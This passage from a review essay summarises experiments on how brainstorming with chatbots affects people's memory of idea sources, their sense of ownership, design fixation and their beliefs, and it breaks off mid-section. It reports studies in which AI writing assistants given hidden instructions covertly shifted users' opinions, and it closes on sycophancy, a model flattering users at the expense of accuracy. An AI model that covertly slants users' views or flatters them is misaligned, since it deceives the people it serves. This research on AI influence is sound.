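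*Who—or What—Told You?* (Metzger, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 German speakers imagined they were preparing for a pub quiz. They read 84 trivia statements, each on a simplified screenshot of one of six websites. Three sites carried AI-written content, like ChatGPT, and three carried human-written content, like Wikipedia. After a short unrelated task, participants took a surprise test on the 84 statements mixed with 42 new ones. For each statement, they had to say which website it had come from or that it was new.

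People's mistakes about where they read something can show whether they remember that it came from an AI. Suppose someone read on ChatGPT that volleyball was invented in Massachusetts. If they have forgotten the website but remember that it was an AI, they will guess another AI, such as Gemini, and not Wikipedia. If they have also forgotten that it was an AI, their wrong guesses will include both kinds of website. Metzger and colleagues used a processing tree model to separate memory for the kind of source from lucky guesses.

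Participants remembered the statements well, with an estimated probability of 0.79 of detecting whether one was old or new, but they remembered almost nothing about the sources. The probability of remembering the exact website was 0.01 for AI sites and 0.05 for human ones. When they had forgotten the website, the probability of remembering whether it was AI or human was 0.00 for AI sites and 0.12 for human ones. Given these estimates and the guessing rate, people would correctly classify the source of about 51% of the AI statements they remembered and about 57% of the human ones, compared with 50% by chance.

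These numbers are much worse than the 39% source memory that Zindulka and colleagues estimated, even though the delay was far shorter. One likely reason is that the Mannheim participants produced nothing themselves, so they could not draw on memories of their own effort. Another is that Metzger and colleagues assigned the statements to websites at random, which rules out the style problem in the Bayreuth experiment. Participants showed hardly any source memory when the text gave no clue to its source.

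Participants barely remembered either the AI or the human websites, so this doesn't show that people are especially bad at remembering AI. Metzger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have ignored the sources altogether. The researchers plan a follow-up in the United States with more prominent sources.

Labeling a text as AI-generated doesn't necessarily make readers remember its source. *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* reports an online experiment in which some readers saw a text with a label naming an AI as its source. Afterwards, 58.5% of them said no source had been given. Of the 159 who recalled a source, 135 correctly named ChatGPT or AI in general, or about 35% of everyone who saw the label.

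### Asking the chatbot

Someone who can't remember whose idea it was might ask the chatbot, if the conversation is still open. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested how well this works with six versions of the open-weight models Gemma and Llama. The test used pairs of words. The user supplied the second word in some pairs, and the model made it up in others. The model then had to classify each second word as the user's or its own.

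When asked immediately after each pair, all six models classified all of their own words correctly. They did much worse when asked only after a whole block of pairs. Without feedback on their answers, they correctly attributed about 76% of the user's words but only 38% of their own, most of which they credited to the user. Telling the models whether each answer was right brought both figures to about 57%.

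Word pairs are very different from research ideas, and stronger models may well do better. But people who have written up an AI's idea tend to think it was theirs, and a model with this bias would tend to agree with them, which makes it less useful for checking their memory.

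## Do people feel that AI-assisted ideas are theirs, and do they claim them?

People who remember that a chatbot wrote something may still sign it with their own name. Others do much of the work themselves and feel that the result isn't really theirs. Bad memory explains neither case, so researchers also ask people how much the work feels like their own and whom they would name as its author.

### Where the feeling comes from

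In the early 2000s, Jon Pierce and other organisational psychologists used the idea of psychological ownership to explain why people come to think of a job or a company as "mine". They proposed that the feeling comes from controlling the thing, knowing it intimately and investing oneself in it. *Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026) applies this to personal goals. Someone who writes their own goal decides what to commit to, learns why they prefer it to the alternatives and puts thought into the wording, whereas someone who receives a goal from a model may do none of this.

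A long conversation with a chatbot can provide one source of the feeling of ownership without the others. A researcher who rejects nine of a model's ten suggestions has a lot of control, but may not understand why the tenth one works. People can also invest themselves in the chatbot. In the survey by Wei and colleagues, several respondents felt they had adapted the AI to themselves so thoroughly that it was now "their AI". Wei and colleagues ask whether this feeling would survive learning that other people set up their chatbots in much the same way.

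### The AI ghostwriter effect

Draxler and colleagues found a gap between whom people thought a text belonged to and whom they named as its author, and coined the term "AI ghostwriter effect" for it.

In the first of the two studies, from July 2022, 30 people each wrote one postcard from New York themselves and got the text of three more from GPT-3. They could change up to 30 words of one GPT-3 card and choose another from three versions, but had to accept the remaining one unchanged. They then uploaded each card to a blog-style website, where they typed the author's name into an empty field.

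Participants marked on a line from "me" to "AI" whom each text should belong to. They said all three kinds of AI card belonged mostly to the AI, with no reliable difference between the kinds, even though they felt more in control when they could edit. But for each kind, only six or seven of the 30 participants named the AI as an author. Half the participants got cards from a model trained on their own writing, which made no detectable difference to ownership.

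The study measured ownership by asking "To whom should this text belong", which calls for a judgement about fairness. Someone could feel attached to a postcard and still think it should belong to the AI. The study is therefore stronger evidence that people contradicted their own judgement than that they felt no ownership.

In the second study (December 2022), 96 new participants each received two finished postcards. They believed that an AI had written one and a human ghostwriter called Sasha the other, though GPT-3 had written both. This time they picked the author from a menu that included the AI and Sasha. For the card they thought the AI had written, 71 named the AI, and for the card they thought Sasha had written, 79 named a human ghostwriter. They also felt slightly more ownership of a card when they thought an AI had written it.

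Draxler and colleagues conclude that people credit human ghostwriters more often than AI ones, but the evidence is weaker than they report. They used McNemar's test, which compares the number of people who credited only the human (b) with the number who credited only the AI (c). The test statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c). Since b − c is 8, b + c must be at least 8, so the statistic can't exceed 64 / 8 = 8. They report 31.92, which is impossible with these counts. The difference of eight people may still be too large to be chance.

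The two studies differ much more from each other. Among people who took a finished AI card unchanged, 23% named the AI when they filled in an empty field, and 74% did when they chose from a menu. The menu probably explains much of this difference, because it showed people that an AI could count as an author. ChatGPT's release between the two studies may also have contributed, as may the text about ghostwriters that the second group had just read.

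### What makes AI text feel more like one's own

*Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (Joshi and Vogel, 2024) tested whether people feel more ownership of a story when they write longer prompts. Thirty-one people each wrote one short story themselves and prompted GPT-3.5 to write others, with a different required prompt length each time. Each story was 150 to 200 words long and based on three given nouns. Participants rated ownership and mental demand on scales from 1 to 7.

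| What the person wrote | Minutes spent | Mental demand | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 3-word prompt | 5.3 | 1.6 | 1.80 |
| A prompt of 50–100 words | 3.9 | 2.7 | 3.90 |
| A prompt of 150–200 words | 8.4 | 3.9 | 4.57 |
| The whole story | 9.5 | 4.1 | 6.29 |

The longest prompts took people almost as much time and thought as writing the story themselves, but they felt much less ownership of the result. Even longer prompts didn't increase ownership. In a second experiment with 34 people, ownership was 4.69 with a 150-word minimum and 4.54 with a 200-word minimum, which made the prompt at least as long as the story. Effort seems to increase ownership, but it doesn't make up for a model having written the final sentences.

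How much ownership people feel also depends on the AI's role and the size of its suggestions. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) reviews experiments in which people felt less ownership when the AI wrote than when it edited, and less when it suggested whole paragraphs than when it suggested sentences.

Small AI suggestions can lower people's sense of ownership over a text, even when they ask for them. In *Who Owns the Text?*, 176 people wrote an email without AI, a proposal with one-sentence suggestions on request, and a cover letter with similar suggestions from "Emma", an AI presented as a writing coach. On a seven-point scale, their sense of ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal than for the email, and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. The kind of text could explain some of the difference, because nobody wrote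 a proposal or a cover letter without AI.

A second result from the same experiment doesn't have this problem. People randomly assigned to get suggestions in the style of their own earlier writing felt 0.43 points more ownership, even though they used about five percentage points more of the AI's text. Their sense of ownership in this case depended on how much the words sounded like their own.

### From text to ideas

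All of these experiments measured ownership of a text, but *Partnering with Generative AI* (Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel, 2025) measured ownership of ideas. In the study, 486 people in Britain tried to invent new uses for car features such as cameras and speakers. In one version, the model rewrote the person's short initial idea. In another, it suggested alternatives and ways to develop them. In a third, it offered alternatives based on analogies with other fields, then asked questions about the one the person chose.

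People felt more ownership when the model asked questions than when it rewrote their idea. The difference was 0.57 standard deviations, usually considered a medium effect. Ownership was not significantly higher when the model made suggestions than when it rewrote the idea. Maier and colleagues read a sample of 20 conversations from each condition and found that 90% of the people whose idea the model had rewritten accepted the new version without adding anything.

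One participant in the question version started with the idea of using car cameras for video calls. After the model pointed out that the cameras work in low light and infrared, the participant turned the idea into a system for detecting threats. The participant made that change, but the model supplied the fact that led to it. Asking questions can therefore make people feel more ownership even though the model still influences the idea.

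The questions also made people work harder, but differences in workload explained only 3% of the differences in ownership. This fits Joshi and Vogel's finding that equal effort doesn't bring equal ownership. The ownership scale complicates this, because one of its statements was "I have made substantial contributions to the content of the resulting idea". People who agree with that are partly expressing a belief about who did what, and the belief could be wrong.

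It is less clear what happens to ownership over many turns. In *Vibe Interventions* (Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues, 2026), 300 people named a goal, such as walking more, and most received an app that a model had built for it. Those whose app drew on their own interests felt more ownership than those with a generic AI-built app. Letting people revise the app by describing changes had no detectable effect. People who made more revisions felt less ownership, but revising may not be the cause, since people who disliked their app had more reason to keep changing it. Still, the results count against the idea that a person who keeps steering the model will come to feel like the author.

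### Ownership and what people do next

How people feel about an idea could affect whether they act on it. Chi and colleagues had 470 American adults write a reflection on the past year. Half then wrote three goals for themselves. The others received three goals that GPT-5.2 had written from their reflection, and retyped them word for word so that both groups typed their goals.

The model's goals were more specific and easier to measure than the goals people wrote themselves, and both human raters and another model scored them higher. But people who received the model's goals rated their ownership at 4.19 out of 7, compared with 6.22 for people who wrote their own. The drop in ownership was larger among people with less confidence in their abilities, who may be the most likely to ask an AI for help. Two weeks later, 332 participants returned. Among them, 72.8% of those who had written their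 own goals said they had acted on at least two, compared with 46.6% of those who had received the model's.

Chi and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect of authorship on later action ran through ownership. Their estimate was 32%, but it is very uncertain. The part that ran through ownership was 0.41 on the model's scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.81, so the true share could be close to zero or much larger than 32%.

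The study randomly assigned who wrote the goals, but not how much ownership each person felt. Participants rated their ownership before they had a chance to act on the goals, so acting can't have caused the rating, but something else could have caused both. For example, the model may have chosen goals that people didn't want, since participants also rated its goals lower for reflecting "what I truly want" (4.92 against 6.30). Chi and colleagues treat that lower score as a result of lost ownership, but they collected both ratings in the same session, so people could instead have felt less ownership because the goals didn't reflect what they wanted.

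### How much credit people give the AI

Feeling that an idea is yours is different from deciding how much credit to give a partner. *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (He, Houde and Weisz, 2025) asked 155 people in office and technical jobs to imagine writing a document at a large technology company with a partner's help. The survey randomly described the partner as either an "AI system" or a "colleague". Participants then said how much authorship credit the partner deserved, depending on the kind and amount of help and whether the partner had been asked for it.

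Participants consistently gave the AI less credit than a colleague for the same contribution. They still gave it some credit, and how much depended on what it had contributed and who had taken the initiative. They also thought it was important to disclose the AI's involvement.

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026) found that students who used ChatGPT felt less ownership of their code than students who used ordinary web search. The 55 students in the analysis solved three introductory programming problems with one tool or the other. The ChatGPT group called 45% of the code they submitted their own, compared with 81% for the web search group. On a five-point scale of psychological ownership, the groups averaged 2.92 and 4.30, respectively.

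Of the 29 students who used ChatGPT, only two claimed sole authorship, 16 would have acknowledged ChatGPT or listed it as a secondary author, and 11 considered it an equal or the main author. So 27 of the 29 would have credited the AI in some way, which looks like the reverse of the ghostwriter effect. But the students chose from a scale that included ChatGPT, and they were answering researchers in a study with no grade at stake.

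The 45% average may also combine two different groups. Bergh and colleagues noticed that 15 of these students pasted the task into ChatGPT and accepted its solution, while 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it. A student in the second group could reasonably claim most of the code.

### Forgetting, custom and self-interest

Someone who wrongly leaves the AI out may have forgotten its part, as many participants did in Zindulka and colleagues' memory test. They may never have noticed it, since an AI can shape small decisions without the user always recognising it, as Ye points out. They may also think that nobody credits a tool, or want the credit for themselves.

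The postcard study by Draxler and colleagues largely rules out forgetting, since participants named the author in the same session, just after watching the AI produce the text. It is harder to tell whether they were following custom or self-interest. Several participants described the AI as just a tool, and one compared it to Word or Google Docs, which nobody lists as an author. Another worried that readers would be offended "if they thought I couldn't be bothered" to write the text. But participants said these things when asked whether labelling AI text should be mandatory, so they may not have had the same reasons in mind when they filled in the author field.

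Most people named the AI when it was on the menu, though they could have left it out just as easily. This suggests that people leave the AI out of an empty field more from custom than from a strong wish for credit. The evidence isn't conclusive, because ignoring a listed option may feel more dishonest than leaving something out of an empty field.

He and colleagues' survey comes closest to isolating the effect of custom. Participants read what the partner had done, so they had nothing to forget, and the documents were imaginary, so they had no real credit to gain. They still gave the AI less credit than a human partner. This shows what people think an AI deserves, which may differ from the credit they would give it on a document that affects their own promotion. Outside the laboratory, some respondents in Wei and colleagues' survey did act out of self-interest, keeping quiet about AI to protect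 their share of the credit.

There is evidence for each of these reasons, but it comes from different settings and can't show how common each is in ordinary work. An experiment could separate them by asking people in private, a week after a brainstorming session, where each idea came from, and then asking them to write a public author line. Someone who correctly identifies the AI's ideas in private but leaves the AI out in public hasn't forgotten where those ideas came from. If people leave the AI out more often when sole authors can win a prize, at least some of them are acting out of self-interest.

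## Do the AI's ideas limit what people think of next?

Someone may correctly remember an idea as their own, even though they would never have thought along those lines without an earlier suggestion from the chatbot.

### Anchoring and design fixation

Anchoring happens when an early suggestion pulls later judgements or ideas towards it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known demonstration in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and asked people what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median answer was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

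Design fixation means staying close to the features of an example one has seen while trying to invent something new. Researchers measure it by counting copied features. *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual test, which David Jansson and Steven Smith established in 1991. Some participants got only a design problem, while others also got an example solution. Both groups produced about as many designs, but those who had seen the example produced designs closer to it. In a later experiment, the designs of participants who had seen an example were also less flexible and less original.

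### How a suggestion could narrow the search

Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues illustrate fixation with a team planning environmentally friendly transport for a city. Somebody suggests electric buses, and the team spends an hour on other electric vehicles until an intern who arrived late asks about bicycles, which everyone in the room already knew about.

One possible explanation comes from a theory called Search for Ideas in Associative Memory, which says that people start with a cue that brings related knowledge to mind, then turn this knowledge into ideas until they run out and need a new cue. "Electric bus" makes electric trams and scooters easier to think of, but may make bicycles harder. Memory researchers have found that if people learn a list of words and then see some of them again, they recall fewer of the others. One explanation is that the words they have just seen keep coming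 back to mind and block the rest.

In *Innovating with Generative AI*, De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026) argue that chatbots tend to suggest typical ideas, and that reading these makes it harder for a person to recall alternatives. They draw on earlier studies and don't test the argument themselves. One of those studies found that asking for bolder and more distinct ideas made a model's ideas more varied but had almost no effect on the variety of people's ideas.

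A suggestion can also end the search early because it seems good enough. *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026) reports that programmers spent longer generating ideas when they worked without a language model. Those who used one didn't put the time they saved into creative thinking, but their programs contained about as many unique ideas as those written without one. People may also stop sooner in experiments than in work they care about. According to *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), participants without proper incentives may accept the first suggestion to finish quickly.

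In an invented example, a librarian wants more teenagers to visit, and a chatbot suggests an app that awards points for borrowing books. She first asks what the points could buy, then how to keep teenagers from borrowing books just for the points. Next, she proposes a competition between school classes, and the chatbot works out the rules.

All three messages are about the app, and nobody has asked why teenagers stay away, though each message is sensible and the competition is her own idea. If she had thought about that question first, she might have remembered that the library closes half an hour after school ends. The chatbot may not bring it up either. De Freitas and colleagues note that a model's early output also pulls its later output towards related ideas.

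The librarian may have considered the alternatives and decided the app was best. A single conversation can't show whether she was fixated, so researchers compare people who saw suggestions with people who didn't.

### Designers with an image generator

Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues gave 60 people 20 minutes to sketch as many avatars as they could for a kind and caring chatbot. Everyone saw the same example, a robot with 14 features that the researchers could look for in the sketches. Twenty people worked without a tool, 20 could search Google Images, and 20 could use the image generator Midjourney (V4, the standard version in May 2023). All had some experience in visual design, but few had worked in the industry.

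Two raters who didn't know the aims of the experiment counted the copied features. Raters also sorted all 277 sketches into 83 types. Variety was the number of types a person drew, and originality was higher when fewer other people had drawn the same type. The table gives the estimated probability that each tool led to worse results than having no tool.

| Outcome | Google Images | Midjourney V4 |
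|---|---|---|
| More features copied from the example | 98% | Over 99% |
| Fewer sketches | 98% | 76% |
| Less variety | 92% | 86% |
| Less originality | 80% | 97% |

These probabilities don't show how large the effects were. The statistical model implies that a typical sketch shared about 3.3 of the 14 features with the example when people had no tool, 4.6 with Google Images and 4.9 with Midjourney. Midjourney lowered originality by only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, which Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call negligible. They conclude that AI users had fewer, less varied and less original ideas, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for copying. Google Images led to nearly as much copying, so much of the effect may come from looking at pictures of any kind.

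The lower number of sketches may be due to less time spent sketching and have little to do with memory. Everyone had 20 minutes, and people with a tool spent some of that time writing prompts or looking at pictures. Once the analysis accounted for sketching time, there was no longer good evidence that Midjourney reduced the number of sketches.

Part of the copying seems to have started with the prompts. More than half of the 117 prompts contained "robot", "chatbot" or "chatbox", and 44% of the resulting images showed humanoid robots similar to the example. Sketches tended to share more features with the example when the images just before them did too (a correlation of 0.56). This correlation doesn't prove that the images caused the copying, because someone who already had a robot in mind would both ask for robots and draw them.

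The score also misses some fixation. One participant entered the prompt "goddess", then drew several similar women's faces that closely resembled Midjourney's images. The sketches scored low on fixation because they had little in common with the example robot. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this "fixation displacement", because the person fixates on the AI's images instead of the original example.

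The results may differ with newer image generators. People had to wait for Midjourney V4's images, so a faster tool would leave them more time to sketch. Other studies suggest that people copy more from complete, detailed pictures, so better images could increase fixation.

### Thinking first or asking first

If early suggestions narrow the range of ideas people consider, people should do better when they think alone before asking the AI. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, tested this with 60 people and GPT-4. Participants had to come up with arguments for a health claim, such as that putting urine on a jellyfish sting can make the pain worse. Half could use the AI from the start, while the others first had to write at least three ideas of their own.

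People who started with the AI ended up with ideas closer to the AI's than people who thought first, scoring 0.90 against 0.65 on a measure of overlapping words. They also submitted fewer ideas (3.9 against 5.6 on average), but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.063). The variety of each person's ideas did not differ significantly between the groups.

The difference in overlap is weaker evidence of fixation than it seems. People who thought first submitted an average of 5.6 ideas and had to write three before they could see any from the AI, so more than half of their ideas came before there was anything to copy. The other group may have adopted the AI's suggestions without having trouble thinking of alternatives. To test for fixation, researchers would have to compare the ideas people think of by themselves after seeing AI ideas with those they think of when they have seen none.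 Qin and colleagues had no group that worked entirely without AI.

Starting with the AI lowered people's confidence in their creativity from 5.1 to 4.6 on a seven-point scale. Confidence barely changed among those who thought on their own first. One participant who started with the AI said "it was difficult to think of something more creative than AI". People who feel this way may stop looking for alternatives even if they could still find some.

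A larger experiment suggests that the best order depends on how much time people have. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to imagine they were on a city council deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had polluted. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes to decide and to justify their decision using seven documents. They could use a GPT-4o chatbot in the first third of that time, in the last third, throughout, or not at all.

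With only 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays, scoring 3.8 on average, mostly for valid arguments and references to the documents, compared with 2.8 for those without it. With 30 minutes, people who began alone tended to do better. People who had the chatbot from the start also remembered less of the documents than those who never had it. The disadvantage remained even when they lost the chatbot after the first ten minutes. This is what we would expect from anchoring, but they may also have read the documents less carefully.

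The 30-minute version of the experiment gives some support for asking the chatbot later. People who had it only for the last ten minutes wrote essays that were less one-sided than those of people who never had it, and included about as many arguments. But the documents allowed only a fixed list of valid arguments, so the experiment can't show whether asking later helps people invent something new.

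*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) reports on ten workshops about the possible effects of AI products, with 54 participants. They used AI less while coming up with ideas and more when grouping them and deciding what to do. Govers and colleagues recommend that an AI offer hints rather than solutions early on, and step in only when people are stuck. The workshops compared teams with and without AI, so they don't show that this timing works better than another.

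### After the AI is gone

An AI's suggestions could keep affecting people after they stop using it. Kumar, Jordan and colleagues looked for such effects in two experiments with GPT-4o, reported in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024). The first tested divergent thinking, or producing many different ideas. In three rounds, 460 people listed creative uses for everyday objects such as a tire. Some worked alone, some saw seven ideas from the AI, and some saw seven strategies for finding ideas. Everyone then played the game Snake for a minute and listed uses for a new object without help.

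In this last round, people who had seen the AI's ideas did about as well as people who had always worked alone. Those who had seen strategies had less original and less varied ideas. This fits the test, since ideas for a tire are of little use for a bottle, but a strategy applies to both. Because the object changed, the experiment can't show whether seeing ideas for one problem limits later thinking about the same problem.

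The second experiment tested convergent thinking, or finding a single correct answer. Its 640 participants had to find a word that connects three others, such as "book" for "shelf", "log" and "worm". People who first received guidance from the AI later solved 10.6 percentage points fewer problems alone than people who received no help (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 18.6). People who received the answers did not do significantly worse. Kumar and colleagues note that the guidance took longer to read, so tiredness may explain part of the result.

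*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite pattern for direct answers. In its three experiments, 1,222 people worked on fractions or reading comprehension. In the first, people who had used GPT-5 for 12 fraction problems solved 57% of the next three without it, compared with 74% for people who had never used it in the experiment. The AI had probably helped some weaker participants meet the minimum score for inclusion, so the researchers added a test beforehand and ran the experiment again. The gap shrank to 71% versus 77%.

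In this second experiment, people who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The hints were also replies to participants' own questions, whereas Kumar's participants all read guidance they hadn't asked for. People who had asked for answers also skipped more problems. Solving fraction problems is very different from brainstorming, but giving up early could limit a search for ideas too.

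These tests all took place within minutes. *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) followed 61 students for a month. About half used ChatGPT for creative tasks on five consecutive days, and everyone worked without it on day 7 and day 30. The ChatGPT users did better while they had it, then mostly fell back to the level of the other students, but not below it. One of the paper's tables shows them ahead on novelty on day 30.

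Former ChatGPT users' ideas did remain more alike. On day 30, the average similarity between ideas was 0.39 among them and 0.33 among the other students. On day 7, the first day without ChatGPT, it was 0.36 and 0.33, so the gap had grown by day 30. If the gap came from a lasting habit of thought, it would probably have shrunk. The day-30 result also comes from a single task, listing uses for a sponge, and similarity among students who never used ChatGPT varied from 0.30 to 0.48 depending on the day's task. Some students may also have kept using ChatGPT in between. The study gives reason to look for lasting effects, but it can't establish that five days of use cause them.

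### When examples widen the search

The theory that explains fixation also explains why examples can help. Someone who has run out of ideas needs a new cue, and an example from a distant field can remind them of knowledge they weren't using. An example from a closer field mostly reminds them of what they were already thinking about.

AI tools that offer analogies provide some evidence for this. *Leveraging LLMs for Design Ideation* (2025) describes a tool that guides designers through a structured session and gives them analogies as inspiration. Ideas people developed with it got higher ratings, but according to the paper, further analysis is needed to separate the AI's contribution from the structure's. An experiment could do so by giving everyone the same session and randomly varying only how remote the AI's examples are.

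The amount of detail in an example also seems to matter. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Cheng, Mugge and Schoormans in which designers who saw only parts of photographs were less fixated. De Freitas and colleagues describe a similar approach for design contests, where people who see leading entries tend to produce better but less original work. To keep the gain in quality, an AI can create variants that preserve what makes a design work but change how it looks, so designers have less surface detail to copy.

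Users can also ask for variety. One of the Midjourney users started with prompts such as "dragon", moved on to an Einstein-themed robot, then dropped it and drew an abstract design unlike the example. De Freitas and colleagues suggest asking a model to answer as a particular person, such as a software engineer who collects stamps, though some personas work better than others. In *IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), simple prompts made language models' ideas more original, but the experiment didn't test whether people who read those ideas then had better ideas themselves.

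It also matters which part of the work people hand over. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance*, programmers who came up with the ideas themselves and used the model to write or check the code had more creative moments and produced more diverse solutions than those who relied on it for ideas. The first group may have been more creative to begin with. But working this way also avoids the problem in the librarian's conversation, because the person chooses a direction before the model suggests one.

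## Can brainstorming with an AI change what people believe?

A person can know exactly which ideas came from a chatbot and still form a new belief from the conversation. The librarian who wants more teenagers to visit may remember that the chatbot suggested the app, yet become convinced, without seeing any evidence, that teenagers borrow more books when they earn points for it. A memory test like Zindulka and colleagues' would miss this change because it measures whether people remember where an idea came from, not whether they think it is true.

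Researchers have mostly studied such changes with opinions on public issues, which are easy to measure in a survey.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant favour social media in one group and criticise it in the other.

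Participants' posts leaned towards the assistant's side, and so did their answers in a later survey. The survey is better evidence of a change in belief, because participants could have accepted suggestions in their posts just to finish sooner. Of those with the favourable assistant, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Survey answers shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and by 0.19 in the opposite direction with the critical one, both usually considered small effects. On average, participants had written 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves.

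Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it.

The study also offers weak evidence that people mistake a new opinion for an old one. At the end, participants reported what they had thought of social media before the task. The assistants were randomly assigned, so the groups should have given similar answers, but the assistant shifted these answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation. Jakesch and colleagues mention this only as a flaw in their measure of earlier opinions. It could mean that some people remembered their new opinion as the one they had always held, but they may also have wanted to seem consistent. A better test would be to ask people to recall an opinion they had given weeks earlier.

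Interviews suggest how an assistant's point becomes part of someone's own thinking. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) had 19 people do a similar task and then watch a replay of their writing. Many had stopped looking for their own points and started judging whether they agreed with the assistant's. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". People then added their own experiences to the suggested points. They felt in control because they could delete anything, but they could not choose which points the assistant showed them.

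Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. After someone saw a suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in their post were about four times higher, and the odds that they wrote about it in their own words were 1.65 times higher. Part of this association arises because the assistant continued whatever people had typed, so someone already writing about addiction would get more suggestions about addiction. People with the critical assistant also wrote more about addiction and bullying than people who wrote alone, which is more convincing evidence that the suggestions influenced what people wrote.

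### Other topics, and warnings that didn't help

Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell University, worked on both studies and has since tested other topics with his colleagues. Dolan (2026) describes two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized tests in education. Some wrote alone, some wrote with an AI assistant that favoured the tests, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. The assistant moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than the list did.

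About 30% of the people who had the assistant accepted none of its words, but the shift appeared among them too. This is striking because Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so we would expect those who accepted nothing to agree with it less than average.

For the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who wrote with an assistant shifted their opinions towards the assistant's side, while those who wrote without one did not. The researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias beforehand and told others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift.

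*Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making*, a 2024 paper on politically slanted chatbots, likewise reports that people who recognised the bias were no less affected by it, though people who said they knew more about AI were slightly less affected. One possible reason is that people who are warned about a slant still don't have the missing arguments. As a precaution, Naaman writes down his thoughts before he asks an AI for help, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

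None of these writing experiments shows how long the change lasts. The closest evidence comes from conversations in which an AI openly tried to persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that the AI shifted attitudes by 12.9 percentage points right after the conversation, but the shift had shrunk to 1.9 points when measured again 5 to 10 months later. Opinions that people helped write down might last longer or fade just as much.

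### Did the AI persuade people, or did they persuade themselves?

Psychologists have long known that people can persuade themselves of a view by writing in its favour. They may adjust their opinion to fit what they wrote, infer their opinion from it, or have one side's arguments fresh in mind. Someone might therefore object that the writing, rather than the AI, changed people's opinions.

The control groups rule out part of this objection. People who wrote alone about the same topic did not change their views, so writing about an issue isn't enough to produce the effect. The group that read the list shows that reading the arguments doesn't explain the whole effect either.

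But the controls don't rule out that the assistant works through self-persuasion. It may have led people to write a more one-sided text, and writing that text may have changed their minds. This could be true even of people who accepted no suggestions, since they could still have put the assistant's points in their own words. To test this, researchers would need another group to write an equally one-sided text without AI. If that group's opinions shifted just as much, writing the text would explain the change. The assistant would still have caused it, because people would have written something more balanced without the assistant.

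### Brainstorming with a chatbot that takes sides

Unlike with autocomplete, people in a conversation ask for ideas and can argue with the replies. In *Exploring the Impact of AI Value Alignment in Collaborative Ideation*, Guo, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2024) had 180 people brainstorm solutions to practical problems, once alone and once with a GPT-4 chatbot. The problems touched on economic policy, automation or workplace hierarchy. The researchers instructed the chatbot to support one side, support the other, or see the merits of both, so its position sometimes matched a participant's values and sometimes opposed them.

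Another GPT-4 model scored the values in each final idea from 0 to 10, and its scores agreed well with human ratings on a sample. On the automation problems, for example, 10 meant strong support for automation and 0 meant a strong preference for human work. Across the three subjects, ideas averaged 7.5 when people used a chatbot that leaned toward the high end of the scale, 3.7 when it leaned toward the low end, and 5.9 when people worked alone. With a neutral chatbot, the average was 5.5, too close to 5.9 to count as a difference.

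People also felt less ownership after working with a chatbot. Their average rating fell from 3.87 out of 5 when they worked alone to between 2.59 and 2.98, with no reliable difference between chatbots that shared their values and those that opposed them. How much people felt the chatbot had influenced them was unrelated to how far their ideas had moved.

This doesn't show that anyone's values changed, because Guo and colleagues measured values only beforehand. Someone can write a plan for automating a warehouse and still dislike automation as much as before. The fall in people's sense of ownership also suggests that they didn't immediately mistake the AI's ideas for their own. They might have made that mistake a week later, when they were less likely to remember the source.

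### When the idea comes back with praise

One of Guo's participants complained that the chatbot had only "parrotted back my own idea". This is a mild case of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. Sycophancy probably arises partly because companies train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly.

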